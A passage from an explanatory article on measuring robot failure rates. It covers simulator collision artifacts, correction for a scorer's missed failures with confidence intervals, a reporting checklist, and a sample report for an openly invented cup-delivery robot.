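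Abuelsamen found a more serious case in *Learning Dexterous Object Handover* (2025), in which Frau-Alfaro and colleagues simulate one robot hand taking an object from another. Their 94% success rate for a short prism includes episodes in which the object passed through the giver's hand because the simulator failed to resolve a collision. This can't happen with a physical robot, so the tester should either count such episodes as failures or exclude them and report how many were excluded.

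Small differences in the criterion can also have a large effect. *DexTrack*, another method in the survey, has two sets of thresholds for success, and switching between them can change the success rate of the same trials by nearly 20 percentage points. For grasping, one paper requires the robot to hold an object for 20 seconds, while another requires half a second in simulation.

### Correcting for missed failures

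If the tester knows how often the scorer makes mistakes, a simple formula corrects the failure rate. Let s be the share of real failures that the scorer detects, and f the share of real successes that it wrongly marks as failures. If the true failure rate is p, the scorer will report a rate of

q = sp + f(1 − p), so p = (q − f)/(s − f).

Suppose a vision model scores 500 deliveries by the cup robot and marks 60 as failures, so q is 12%. To check the model, a person collects 50 deliveries that definitely failed. The model marked 40 of them as failures, so s is 80%. If the model never marks a success as a failure, f is zero and the corrected failure rate is 0.12/0.8 = 15%. The model has therefore probably missed about 15 failures among the 500 deliveries.

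The interval has to allow for uncertainty in both rates. The delta formula used earlier for stage tests gives the variance of the logarithm of p:

0.88/(500 × 0.12) + 0.2/(50 × 0.8) = 0.0147 + 0.0050 = 0.0197.

The standard deviation is 0.14, and the 95% interval for the failure rate is 11% to 20%. Without the correction, the Wilson interval would be 9.4% to 15.1%, which barely includes the corrected estimate. For a safety claim, the tester can combine Clopper–Pearson limits with a Bonferroni correction. The scored failure rate is then at most 15.2% and the detection rate at least 66.3%, so the true failure rate is at most 15.2/66.3 = 23%.

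False alarms matter more when failures are rare. If the model also marks 2% of successes as failures, the corrected rate in this example falls from 15% to 12.8%. But if the robot fails in only 1% of deliveries, the same model will mark 2.8% of deliveries as failures, and about 70% of those will be false alarms.

The check has to include failures that the model missed. Reviewing only the 60 deliveries marked as failures would reveal false alarms but no misses. The tester could review 100 of the 440 deliveries marked as successes, but would expect to find only three or four missed failures, so the estimate of how many the model missed would be rough. The check also needs to include the same kinds of failure that occur in the test. A model may detect every dropped cup but miss one placed a centimetre off the mat, so a check that uses only dropped cups would overstate the model's accuracy.

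### What to report

Readers also need to know exactly which system the tester measured. Abuelsamen compared 63 papers with their released code. In eight cases the code contradicted the paper, and in several others it was for a later version than the one in the paper. The Toyota team discovered after completing its evaluations that it had made a mistake in scaling its training data, and disclosed the mistake because it might have affected the results.

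A report of a failure rate should include:

- the exact criterion for failure, with the time limit and the rules on retries and human help
- the test conditions, and how the tester chose the objects and starting positions
- the versions of the robot, software and policy, and how the team chose the checkpoint
- the numbers of trials started, excluded and scored, with the reasons for exclusions
- failures and trials for each cluster and each stage, as well as in total
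- human interventions and harmful events, whether or not the task succeeded
- who or what scored the trials, and how often the scorer was wrong
- the interval method, its confidence level, whether it is one-sided or two-sided, and how it allows for correlation
- the planned number of trials and the rule for stopping

Abuelsamen also recommends releasing the outcome of every trial. A reader who prefers another interval method or disagrees with an exclusion can then recalculate the result.

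The report of the cup robot's 10 failures in 100 trials could fit into one paragraph. New details, such as the version number, are invented.

> The team tested version 2.3 of the cup robot in one kitchen over five days. The team had chosen the policy checkpoint using earlier trials and left those trials out of these results. A delivery succeeded if the robot put the intact cup on the mat within 120 seconds without human help; retries were allowed. The team planned 100 trials, ten with each of ten objects picked at random from a list of 60 household cups and glasses, and did not stop early. It started 102 trials, excluded two because of power cuts before the robot moved, and repeated both. The robot failed in 10 of the 100 scored trials (10%): six with a wine glass, two with a teacup, one with each of two mugs and none with the other six objects. It found the object in 99 of 100 trials, grasped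 it in 94 of those 99, carried it to the table in 93 of 94 and completed the delivery in 90 of 93. The two trials in which a person intervened count as failures. The robot broke three objects, all in failed trials. Two people from outside the development team scored every video separately and disagreed about one trial, which counts as a failure. The two-sided 95% interval for the failure rate is 1.3% to 31.1% (Clopper–Pearson, with an effective sample size of 21 to allow for correlation between trials with the same object). Counting the two excluded trials as failures would raise the observed rate to 11.8%. The interval applies to objects from this list in this kitchen, and the team has not tested the robot in other kitchens.
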